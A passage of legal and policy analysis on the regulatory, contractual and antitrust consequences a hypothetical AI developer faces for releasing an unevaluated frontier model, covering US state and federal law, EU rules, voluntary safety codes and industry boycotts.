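New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which would include F's downloads. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. It must alert a suitable authority,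 such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If F published neither a framework nor a report on its model, and a court counted these omissions as two violations, the maximum would be $4 million.

New York also requires large developers to register. Under section 1428, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's name, offices, main owners and contacts. The developer must renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator publishes a list of the companies that have filed. A company that fails to file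 faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. A year without filing would cost F $365,000 plus any unpaid share of the regulator's costs, which is little for a company of its size.

Neither state forbids releasing a model merely because it has not been evaluated. A large developer must describe its tests and follow its own framework, but it has considerable freedom to decide how demanding the tests are. F might therefore comply after fairly weak testing, provided it described the tests truthfully. CSIS notes that lawmakers in both states considered requiring outside evaluation but removed the requirement before the bills became law.

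Illinois kept this requirement. According to CSIS, SB 315 requires outside evaluation of frontier developers, in addition to the safety framework, risk assessment and risk reduction that the other states' laws also require. An Illinois regulator would have a clearer complaint against F than regulators in California and New York would, because F could not comply by describing its own tests.

The main laws would affect F as follows, if its model passed all the computing thresholds and F offered a public service in each place:

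| Law | Main steps before or at release | What F risks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, appoint a representative, evaluate the model | Up to €60 million; restriction or recall |
| China's 2023 measures | Complete a security assessment and file the service | Suspension, or blocking from abroad |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Up to $1 million per violation |
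| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Publish the same kinds of document and file a disclosure statement | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation; $1,000 a day for not filing |

### Federal bills on evaluation

No federal statute requires a developer to have its models evaluated before release. Under Executive Order 14409, companies may offer models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, but the scheme is voluntary, as King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains.

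Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal made the strictest proposal in September 2025. Their bill, described in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have the Department of Energy set up a testing programme within 90 days. If a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, nobody could deploy it in interstate or foreign commerce unless its developer took part in the programme. Releasing an open-source model would count as deployment. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, which for F would exceed the EU's maximum fine in under three months.

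Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that the tests would cover loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior". Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Senator Ted Cruz blocked a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, on 29 September 2026. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can stop, and that Cruz objected, so the Senate did not vote on it. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, Warner and Senator Brian Schatz had introduced the bill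 five days earlier. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

Two other bills are easy to confuse with it. On 16 September Senator Rand Paul blocked John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a "kill switch" in advanced models (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Warner had also introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act in July. It would make developers register frontier models and give the National Security Agency the weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day (PolicyRisk, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*). According to King & Spalding, the agency could test a model but not veto its release.

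The July bill (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) defines frontier models as those that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This definition would cover a dangerous model trained with little computing power, which a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss. But F would have to test its model to be sure whether the law covered it.

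In the House, the FRONTIER Act would require outside audits and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senate negotiators also considered letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Those talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

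### Whether federal law overrides the states

*Preemption* means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress can do this by statute, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. As of early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois.

The Trump administration has tried other means of countering state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists an executive order of December 2025, a legislative framework of March 2026 and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. The order created a task force at the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the one prominent case so far, xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced it with a milder law before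 any court had ruled on the suits. The pressure thus had some effect, although the original law was not shown to be invalid.

Congress has been reluctant to override the states without setting rules of its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced a year later, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The office of Lori Trahan, the bill's co-author, said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois "would be federalized" (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive instead. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the change, according to a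 Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Industry groups want one national standard because differing state rules are costly, especially for small companies. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who opposes a proposed three-year limit on state rules, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal law with compulsory audits would probably burden F more than the current laws of California and New York, even if it replaced them.

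### Collecting from a company with no assets

A regulator that fines F can seize its local bank accounts, its shares in a local subsidiary or money that local customers owe it. If F has none of these, the regulator would need a court in N to enforce the fine. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines, criminal laws and taxes. The representative that the EU requires gives the AI Office a point of contact but does not have to pay F's fine.

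Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, about €90 million in total. Clearview had no office in the EU, disputed that European law applied to it, and has apparently not paid. The Dutch authority responded by looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

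A market ban is easier to enforce because regulators can apply it through companies within their reach, such as app stores, cloud providers, payment companies and business customers. On the first day of the EU's ban on AI-generated nudes, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping such apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times. A party state could likewise order local cloud providers to stop offering F's model. F would then lose its revenue there even if it never paid the fine.

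### Weights that people have already downloaded

If the Commission requested a recall, F could only take down its own download page and ask other websites to remove their copies, because it has no control over copies already downloaded. The Commission could still fine F for releasing the model without notification or evaluation.

Regulators can pursue commercial users of the weights. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that retrains a model becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If F clearly excluded the EU from its licence and a European company still built the model into a product for sale there, the guidelines would treat that company as the model's provider, and it would have to evaluate a model it had not made. Private users who run the weights at home are almost impossible to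 supervise.

A law that requires notice before release gives officials a chance to act while F still has the only copy of the weights, whereas New York's transparency report may appear on the day of release. Warner's July bill would have given the government 21 days to warn F or the public, but not to stop the release.

### Free speech and the publication of models

In the United States, F or its users could argue that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that computer source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Supporters of open models apply the same reasoning to weights, which researchers also study and share.

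The government can reply that nobody reads a model's weights for their ideas, and that it is regulating what the model does. In 2001 another appeals court accepted a similar distinction in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. It treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. No American court appears to have decided whether weights are speech. A narrow rule on models that help people build biological weapons would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban on publishing any unregistered model.

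F's foreign status weakens its own claim, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. American users might still rely on their right to receive information from abroad, which the Court recognised in 1965 when it struck down restrictions on delivering foreign communist mail.

The state laws also raise a free speech issue because they require companies to make statements. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer could object similarly to publishing its views on catastrophic risk. California and New York would answer that their laws require facts about a product's safety, which governments have more freedom to demand.

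### How far an American state can reach

The US Constitution gives Congress power over interstate and foreign commerce, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden their trade excessively. Developers have argued that a state also may not control what they do outside its borders. Developers cannot easily release one model for New York and another for the rest of the country, so New York's rules may affect the model that everyone uses.

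The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised almost all the pork Californians ate. The Court upheld the law and rejected a general rule against state laws that have practical effects elsewhere. The RAISE Act looks fairly safe under this ruling, because it treats local and outside developers alike and covers only models with a connection to New York. The Act would be more vulnerable if New York tried to penalise F for a model that nobody had developed, offered or used there.

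New York's courts would also need jurisdiction over F itself. F's contracts with customers in the state would probably be enough, but a few New Yorkers downloading a file from a server in N might not be.

An American state would have a much weaker legal basis for banning F's model if its reason was that N had stayed out of the AI agreement. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, because it interfered with the sanctions Congress had chosen. In 2003 the Court also struck down a California law on Nazi-era insurance policies because it conflicted with the president's diplomacy. California can thus require F to publish its safety framework, but pressuring N to sign a treaty is a matter for the federal government.

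## What follows when a company refuses a voluntary code or pledge

Company F may lawfully decline to sign a voluntary code, but the code can still affect F if someone with power over the company relies on it. For example, a regulator might use the code to decide which companies to inspect, or a court might use it to decide whether F was careless.

### What signing the EU code gives

The clearest example is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last concerns only models with systemic risk. The Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations" and only describes ways to meet the binding duties in the AI Act.

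According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act, and the Commission will focus on checking whether the signatory follows the Code. A company can sign or withdraw at any time. If it opts out of a chapter, it loses the benefit of signing for the duties that chapter covers.

The Commission could still find a company that signs the Code in breach of the Act. Metaverse Law points out that, by the Code's own terms, adherence is not proof of compliance. Under the Act, only companies that follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are presumed to comply, although a law firm's article on Mondaq says that signatories should also enjoy a "presumption of compliance".

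A company that has not signed the Code must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, and must report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests a *gap analysis*, which compares those measures with the Code's. For example, the safety chapter generally calls for independent outside evaluators to test a model. A company that used only its own staff would have to explain why their tests were enough to satisfy the Act, which does not require outside evaluators. F did no evaluation, so it has nothing to put in such an analysis.

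The Commission says providers that don't sign the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. In its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), ALLAI expects non-signatories to face more paperwork and signatories to face fewer audits. A think tank called interface concludes that the Code is probably the practical route for most providers.

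### Meta and xAI

Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on 18 July 2025 that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". He complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. His second complaint has some basis, since the Code describes measures such as outside evaluation in more detail than the Act does. But by not signing, Meta remained free to meet the Act's requirements in another way.

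xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it must therefore demonstrate by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Neither company had changed its position by September 2026, when the Commission listed 21 full signatories and xAI as a partial signatory. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* gave a slightly higher count in summer 2025.

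Neither Meta nor xAI appears to have been publicly penalised for its choice. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of the social network X over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok, but it acted under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that applies to X regardless of what xAI has signed.

Signing a voluntary code does not protect a company from questions. OpenAI and Anthropic are both signatories, and both reportedly received some of the AI Office's first requests for information. The Office seems to have chosen companies more for their safety incidents or their silence than for missing signatures, but the evidence is thin because the Commission has not named the recipients.

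### Whether closer scrutiny is a penalty

Answering extra requests for information takes time and adds to a company's legal fees. If the Commission makes these requests because the company refused to sign, they are a sanction in the broad sense. They are not a penalty if the Commission is only asking for information that signatories have already supplied.

The difference should show once a non-signatory has answered. Suppose F had tested its model properly and sent the AI Office a full gap analysis with the results. If the Office still demanded far more from F than from a signatory with a similar model, it would probably be punishing F for refusing to sign. EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately and to treat comparable companies alike, and F could raise both points in the Court of Justice if the Commission fined it for not answering those demands.

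In the Code's first year, the Commission favoured signatories more openly by promising not to reproach them for violating the Act if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Two lawyers at the firm William Fry questioned how voluntary the Code was, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. But the Commission could not fine any model provider before August 2026, so the promise left signatories little better protected than non-signatories. The Commission now says it will enforce the Act in full against everyone.

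Signatories gain a lasting advantage from Article 101 of the Act, under which the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Suppose F and a signatory of the same size commit the same breach, and the Commission fines F €60 million and the signatory €40 million. The Commission would call the difference a discount for cooperation, while F would see it as a penalty for not signing. The discount is easy to defend if the signatory's commitments made its model safer, but not if the signatory ignored them.

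### Public contracts

Governments buy a lot of software, and they can refuse to buy AI from developers that do not follow a safety code. A developer has no general right to a public contract, so a government can turn it down without accusing it of wrongdoing. But procurement law limits the conditions a public buyer may set.

In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Dutch province's requirement that the coffee and tea it bought carry two named labels, one for organic farming and one for fair trade. The Court held that the province could require the qualities behind the labels but had to accept other proof of them. By the same reasoning, a public buyer in the EU could require independent safety tests but should accept equivalent tests from a developer that has not signed the Code. The requirement must also concern the product being bought, not the developer's policies in general.

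American states cannot always use their purchasing to punish companies. Wisconsin once refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. The Supreme Court struck the policy down in 1986 because the state was using its purchases to enforce a law that Congress had left to a federal agency. States have more freedom with AI for now, since Congress has not passed a comparable law on frontier models.

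State N has little recourse under trade law. The main WTO rules on goods exempt government purchases, and the separate Agreement on Government Procurement binds only the WTO members that have joined it. If N has not joined, party states can generally keep F out of their public contracts.

### Certified developers and California's SB 813

A legislature can also encourage certification by protecting certified developers in court. California considered this in SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, but dropped the idea before the bill became law. According to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. F could lawfully have stayed out,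 but it would not have had this presumption.

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is much weaker. It requires a state agency to set, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating expert auditors as *independent verification organizations*. A developer may pay such an auditor at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

Under section 8898.4, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, no developer has to hire one of these auditors or undergo an audit to operate in California. Failing to meet one of the law's standards does not by itself make a developer liable. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, the fact that an audit took place under such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

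That last provision covers only audits that took place. If criminals used F's model to attack a Californian hospital and the hospital sued F, the provision would not require the court to count the missing audit against F. The hospital could still argue, under ordinary negligence law, that a careful developer would have had its model audited.

The early version of SB 813 would also have given private certifiers influence over other people's legal rights, which American constitutional law restricts. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of the coal industry set working hours and wages for the rest. The Court objected that the law let companies regulate competitors whose interests conflicted with theirs. Four years later, it upheld a new coal law that let private boards propose prices but left the decision to a federal commission. In 2025,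 it used similar reasoning to uphold a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy fund.

Those cases concerned federal laws, but *Carter* relied partly on due process, which also binds the states. A state would therefore take a serious risk if it required F to obey whatever rules its competitors agreed on. The final SB 813 looks safe because a public agency sets the criteria, developers choose whether to hire an auditor, and courts decide who is liable.

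### Codes as evidence, and insurance

American courts often admit an industry code as evidence of what reasonable care requires, even against a company that never signed it, but they do not treat it as decisive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs had no working radios, missed weather warnings, and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

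A developer could likewise lose a case despite following the industry's code, and a non-signatory could win by showing that its own methods were as good. F has no such methods, and its failure to do any testing would look careless if a court learned that most leading developers had promised to test their models. The hospital would still have to prove that testing would have prevented the attack.

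A code is poor evidence against a company that was not allowed to read it. A court could hardly blame a small developer, for example, for departing from standards that only its larger rivals had seen. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies to settle how it would deal with frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the resulting rules and that smaller developers were unhappy about it.

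Insurers can also put pressure on companies that refuse a safety code. Many already refuse to cover a company against cyberattacks unless its staff use multi-factor authentication. An insurer could similarly charge an AI developer more, or refuse to cover it, until it followed a safety code. The developer can go without insurance unless the law or its customers require it. But if a legislature made insurance compulsory for AI developers, insurers could effectively decide which ones stayed in business. The legislature should then ensure that developers can get cover by showing equivalent safeguards.

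### When signing creates the liability

A company that signs a code and breaks it can be worse off than one that never signed. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A developer that advertises its adherence to a safety code but ignores the code may therefore break the law, even though the code is voluntary. A company that refused to sign and never claimed to follow the code has no such promise to break.

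In 2012, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over how it tracked users of Apple's Safari browser. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Google had claimed to follow the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group, but had not disclosed its data collection as the code required, a charge that a company outside the group could not have faced.

The FTC could seek a penalty because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. For a first deception, the agency usually obtains an order to stop, and the company is fined only if it disobeys. State attorneys general can also sue under their own consumer laws, and in many states consumers can too.

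A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to sign nothing, though the developer would still be responsible for its own advertising. F, for example, could be liable if it called its untested model "proven safe". Section 5 also forbids *unfair* practices, whether or not the company has made a promise. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A case against F would need evidence that its model had injured consumers or was likely to.

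Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a code it claims to be bound by. The commitment must be firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, and the breach must be likely to affect what consumers buy. The directive also forbids companies from falsely claiming to have signed a code.

### What the White House Accord and the Paris Call promise

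Much of the White House Accord is worded as an aspiration. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signers "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. "Shall" or "will" would have made this a promise, but the signers use "will" only in agreeing to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the Accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

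After calling the controls and audits critical, the signers make one firmer statement, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. If a signer never hired an outside auditor, the FTC could cite that sentence. The company would answer that the whole document expresses a shared opinion about good practice. The FTC would have a much stronger case if the company had also told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls, because that would be a false statement of fact. A signer that hired a lenient auditor would be harder to accuse, since the Accord sets no common testing method.

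An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The companies had signed the Accord only the day before, and Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks, so a breach of the Accord cannot have prompted it. An inquiry does not establish that any company deceived its customers.

Companies made firmer promises at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including Meta and xAI, agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). But each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. xAI published only a draft framework in time for the French summit in February 2025, then missed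 its own deadline for the final version. No regulator appears to have acted against it.

The Paris Call also contains some commitments that outsiders could check. According to ABC Color, the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. If a developer advertised its support for the Call but published nothing for years, a regulator could call the advertising misleading. The developers also promised to strengthen their internal oversight, but a failure to do so would be harder to prove.

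The Call's vagueness protects its signatories because, without deadlines, it is hard to say when a company is late. Stanciuc adds that the Call sets no shared risk limits and reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers it toothless.

The Call could still affect F because governments promised in it to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm from AI, including harm that crosses borders. If a party state passes a liability law for that purpose, the law can cover F's sales there even though F didn't sign the Call.

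## Refusals by other companies to deal with a non-participant

Companies in an industry safety regime can pressure an outsider by refusing to do business with it. If Company F skips evaluation, a chip maker could decline its next order, and a cloud provider could stop renting computers to F or offering F's model to customers. An app store could remove F's app, an insurer could refuse to cover F, and rival developers could stop sharing security warnings with it.

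None of these companies has to show that F broke a rule. The main limit on them is competition law (antitrust law in the United States), which treats one company's own decision very differently from an agreement among several.

### One company's own decision

American law generally lets a company choose its customers, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Colgate* in 1919. A cloud provider that considers untested models too risky can turn F away if its contract with F allows this. Three providers could adopt the same policy in the same week without breaking the law if each decided independently. F's lawyers would look for evidence of coordination, such as a message from one provider offering to drop F if the others did.

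A company with great market power has less freedom to refuse to deal. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids monopolisation, and courts have occasionally held a monopolist liable for refusing to deal with a rival. In the EU, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the abuse of a dominant position. Under the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a refusal to supply is generally abusive only if the customer has no real substitute, the refusal would probably eliminate the customer as a competitor, and the supplier has no objective justification. A dominant chip maker could cite safety as its justification, but this would be unconvincing if it kept supplying untested developers in which it owned shares.

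### When American law condemns a boycott outright

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court usually applies the *rule of reason*, which weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. But some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal *per se*, meaning that the court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. Courts sometimes take a "quick look" instead. According to the Federalist Society's *Increasing The FTC'S Burden*, they then ask whether the companies have a plausible justification and do a fuller analysis only if there is one.

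A *group boycott* is an agreement among companies not to deal with someone. Courts may condemn one outright or first examine its effects on competition. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member, Pacific, without notice, reasons or a hearing. Pacific could still buy at the members' prices but lost a yearly rebate, worth about $10,000 in its last year. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to condemn the expulsion outright, because such cooperatives can lower costs and Pacific had not shown that this one had market power or controlled something essential for competing. The lack of a hearing did not affect the result, because antitrust law does not itself require one.

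The Court said that the boycotts it had condemned outright were generally attempts to harm competitors, often by cutting them off from a supply, facility or market they needed. The companies involved were frequently dominant and usually had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market more efficient. A boycott need not have all these features to be illegal per se. If a few developers excluded F from a shared library of safety tests, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, unless F could not sell its model without that library.

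A boycott can also be unlawful under the rule of reason, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Fewer than 100 dentists had agreed not to send x-rays to insurers, which wanted the x-rays to check whether treatments were necessary. The Court did not apply the per se rule, which it said generally applied to boycotts in which powerful companies try to keep suppliers or customers from dealing with a competitor. The dentists still lost because they had jointly denied their customers a service they wanted. The Court rejected their defence that insurers might misjudge the x-rays and harm patients' health.

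The closest precedent for refusing to serve an unevaluated model is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961). A maker of gas heaters alleged that a trade association had denied it a seal of approval after subjective tests influenced by its competitors, and that gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas for its heaters. The Court held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, even if losing one small manufacturer would barely affect the public. An AI safety association could thus award seals to tested models, but its members would run a serious legal risk by agreeing to deny computing power to every model without one.

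### The dress designers who punished copying

In the 1930s, American dress designers had no patents or copyrights on their designs, and other manufacturers sold cheaper copies. The designers asked for legislation but eventually relied on self-help, according to *The Fashion Originators' Guild of America*, a chapter on the history of the dispute. They called copying "style piracy" and set up a private system to suppress it, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941) describes in detail:

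- Members registered their designs with the Guild, which at its height protected 4,000 new designs a month.
- About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate with the boycott of copies. More than half did so only because the Guild threatened to cut off their supplies.
- The Guild sent "shoppers" to inspect stores, and its own trial and appeal tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy.
- It listed cooperating retailers on white cards and the others on red cards, and members could not sell to a retailer on a red card.
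- It audited its members' books and fined those who broke the rules. One paid $1,500, and the Guild announced that the next fine would be $5,000.

Allied textile makers sold cloth only to dress manufacturers who sold only to cooperating retailers. Retailers could hardly do without the Guild's 176 manufacturers, who in 1936 sold more than 60 percent of the women's garments wholesaling at $10.75 or more. Columbia Law School's *A Lost Story of Fashion Week* reports that the boycott reduced the copying of dresses in the $16.75 range by 75 percent.

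The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the Guild to stop, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order. The Guild wanted to prove that its methods were reasonable and protected manufacturers, workers, retailers and consumers. The Court held that the FTC did not have to hear this evidence, because the Guild had set out to destroy a competing kind of business. The Court called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency" that made rules for commerce and punished violations in its own tribunals. Even if every state had treated copying as a legal wrong, the Guild's members could not lawfully have combined to suppress it.

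An industry regime for AI could easily resemble the Guild if it had inspectors, a tribunal, a register of models and a list of developers that members may not supply. Its members could answer that they were protecting the public from dangerous models, whereas the Guild was mainly protecting its own sales. A modern court might therefore be more willing to hear their evidence. But the ruling would be a problem for them, because under it F's competitors have no authority to punish F, even if F has broken the EU's AI Act.

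### European law on rules with a public aim

Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. It also covers *concerted practices*, in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. The European Commission has stressed this point about pricing software, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for a breach.

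The EU's Court of Justice has accepted some private rules that restrict competition for a public purpose. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court upheld the Dutch bar's ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary to keep lawyers independent and protect clients' secrets. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers challenged their suspensions for doping. The Court held that competition law applied to the anti-doping rules but that the swimmers had not shown that the rules were disproportionate. Under these judgments, a private rule must pursue a legitimate aim and restrict competition no more than necessary.

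The Court limited this defence in its *International Skating Union* judgment of 21 December 2023. The Union governs speed skating worldwide and earns money from its own events. Under its rules, skaters who took part in events it had not authorised could be banned, even for life. Two Dutch skaters complained to the Commission after a company planned a new event in Dubai.

The Court accepted that a sports federation may require approval for events, for instance to protect athletes. But a federation that also runs competing events needs clear, objective and non-discriminatory criteria, proportionate penalties and effective outside review. The Union's rules did not meet these requirements, and the Court upheld the finding that they restricted competition *by object*, meaning they were harmful enough by nature that nobody had to prove their effects.

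The *Wouters* defence is not available for such rules, so they can be justified only under Article 101(3), which exempts an agreement if it brings economic benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, contains only indispensable restrictions and leaves substantial competition in place.

An AI code that required independent testing under published criteria might fall under *Wouters*. But if leading developers also ran the approval process and made their cloud partners drop anyone who dealt with F, their position would be much like the Skating Union's.

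EU law can also punish companies for agreeing to be less careful. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, the Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to reduce emissions further than the law required. The signatories of an AI code should therefore not agree to limit their testing to what the code requires.

### The dispute over safety cooperation in 2025 and 2026

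Felstead argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust cases may deter AI developers from joint testing and information sharing. American officials had added to the uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration among competitors. They explained that the guidelines used "outdated analytical methods" and did not deal with technologies such as AI (quoted in American Action Forum, *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*). On 23 February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for public comments on a replacement (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026).

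The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, proposed safe harbours for collaborations whose members have a combined market share of up to 20 percent, or 25 percent for research. These would help small developers more than the leading ones, whose combined share almost certainly exceeds these limits.

The argument became public on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Amodei wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption.

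On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down. The subscribers would have to prove that the companies had agreed on something. Showing that several executives had praised an essay would not be enough.

Officials have mostly said that existing law is enough. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Under a 2014 policy statement, properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Developers could probably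 share warnings about a flaw in a model on the same basis, but agreeing on release dates is much riskier.

An agreement to pause development is the hardest kind to defend. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat it as an agreement to limit output, which is normally illegal per se. He considers a pause easier to defend if each developer contracts separately with a common auditor whose findings would trigger the pauses, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's model. The terms that make a pause effective, such as verification and consequences for defecting, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

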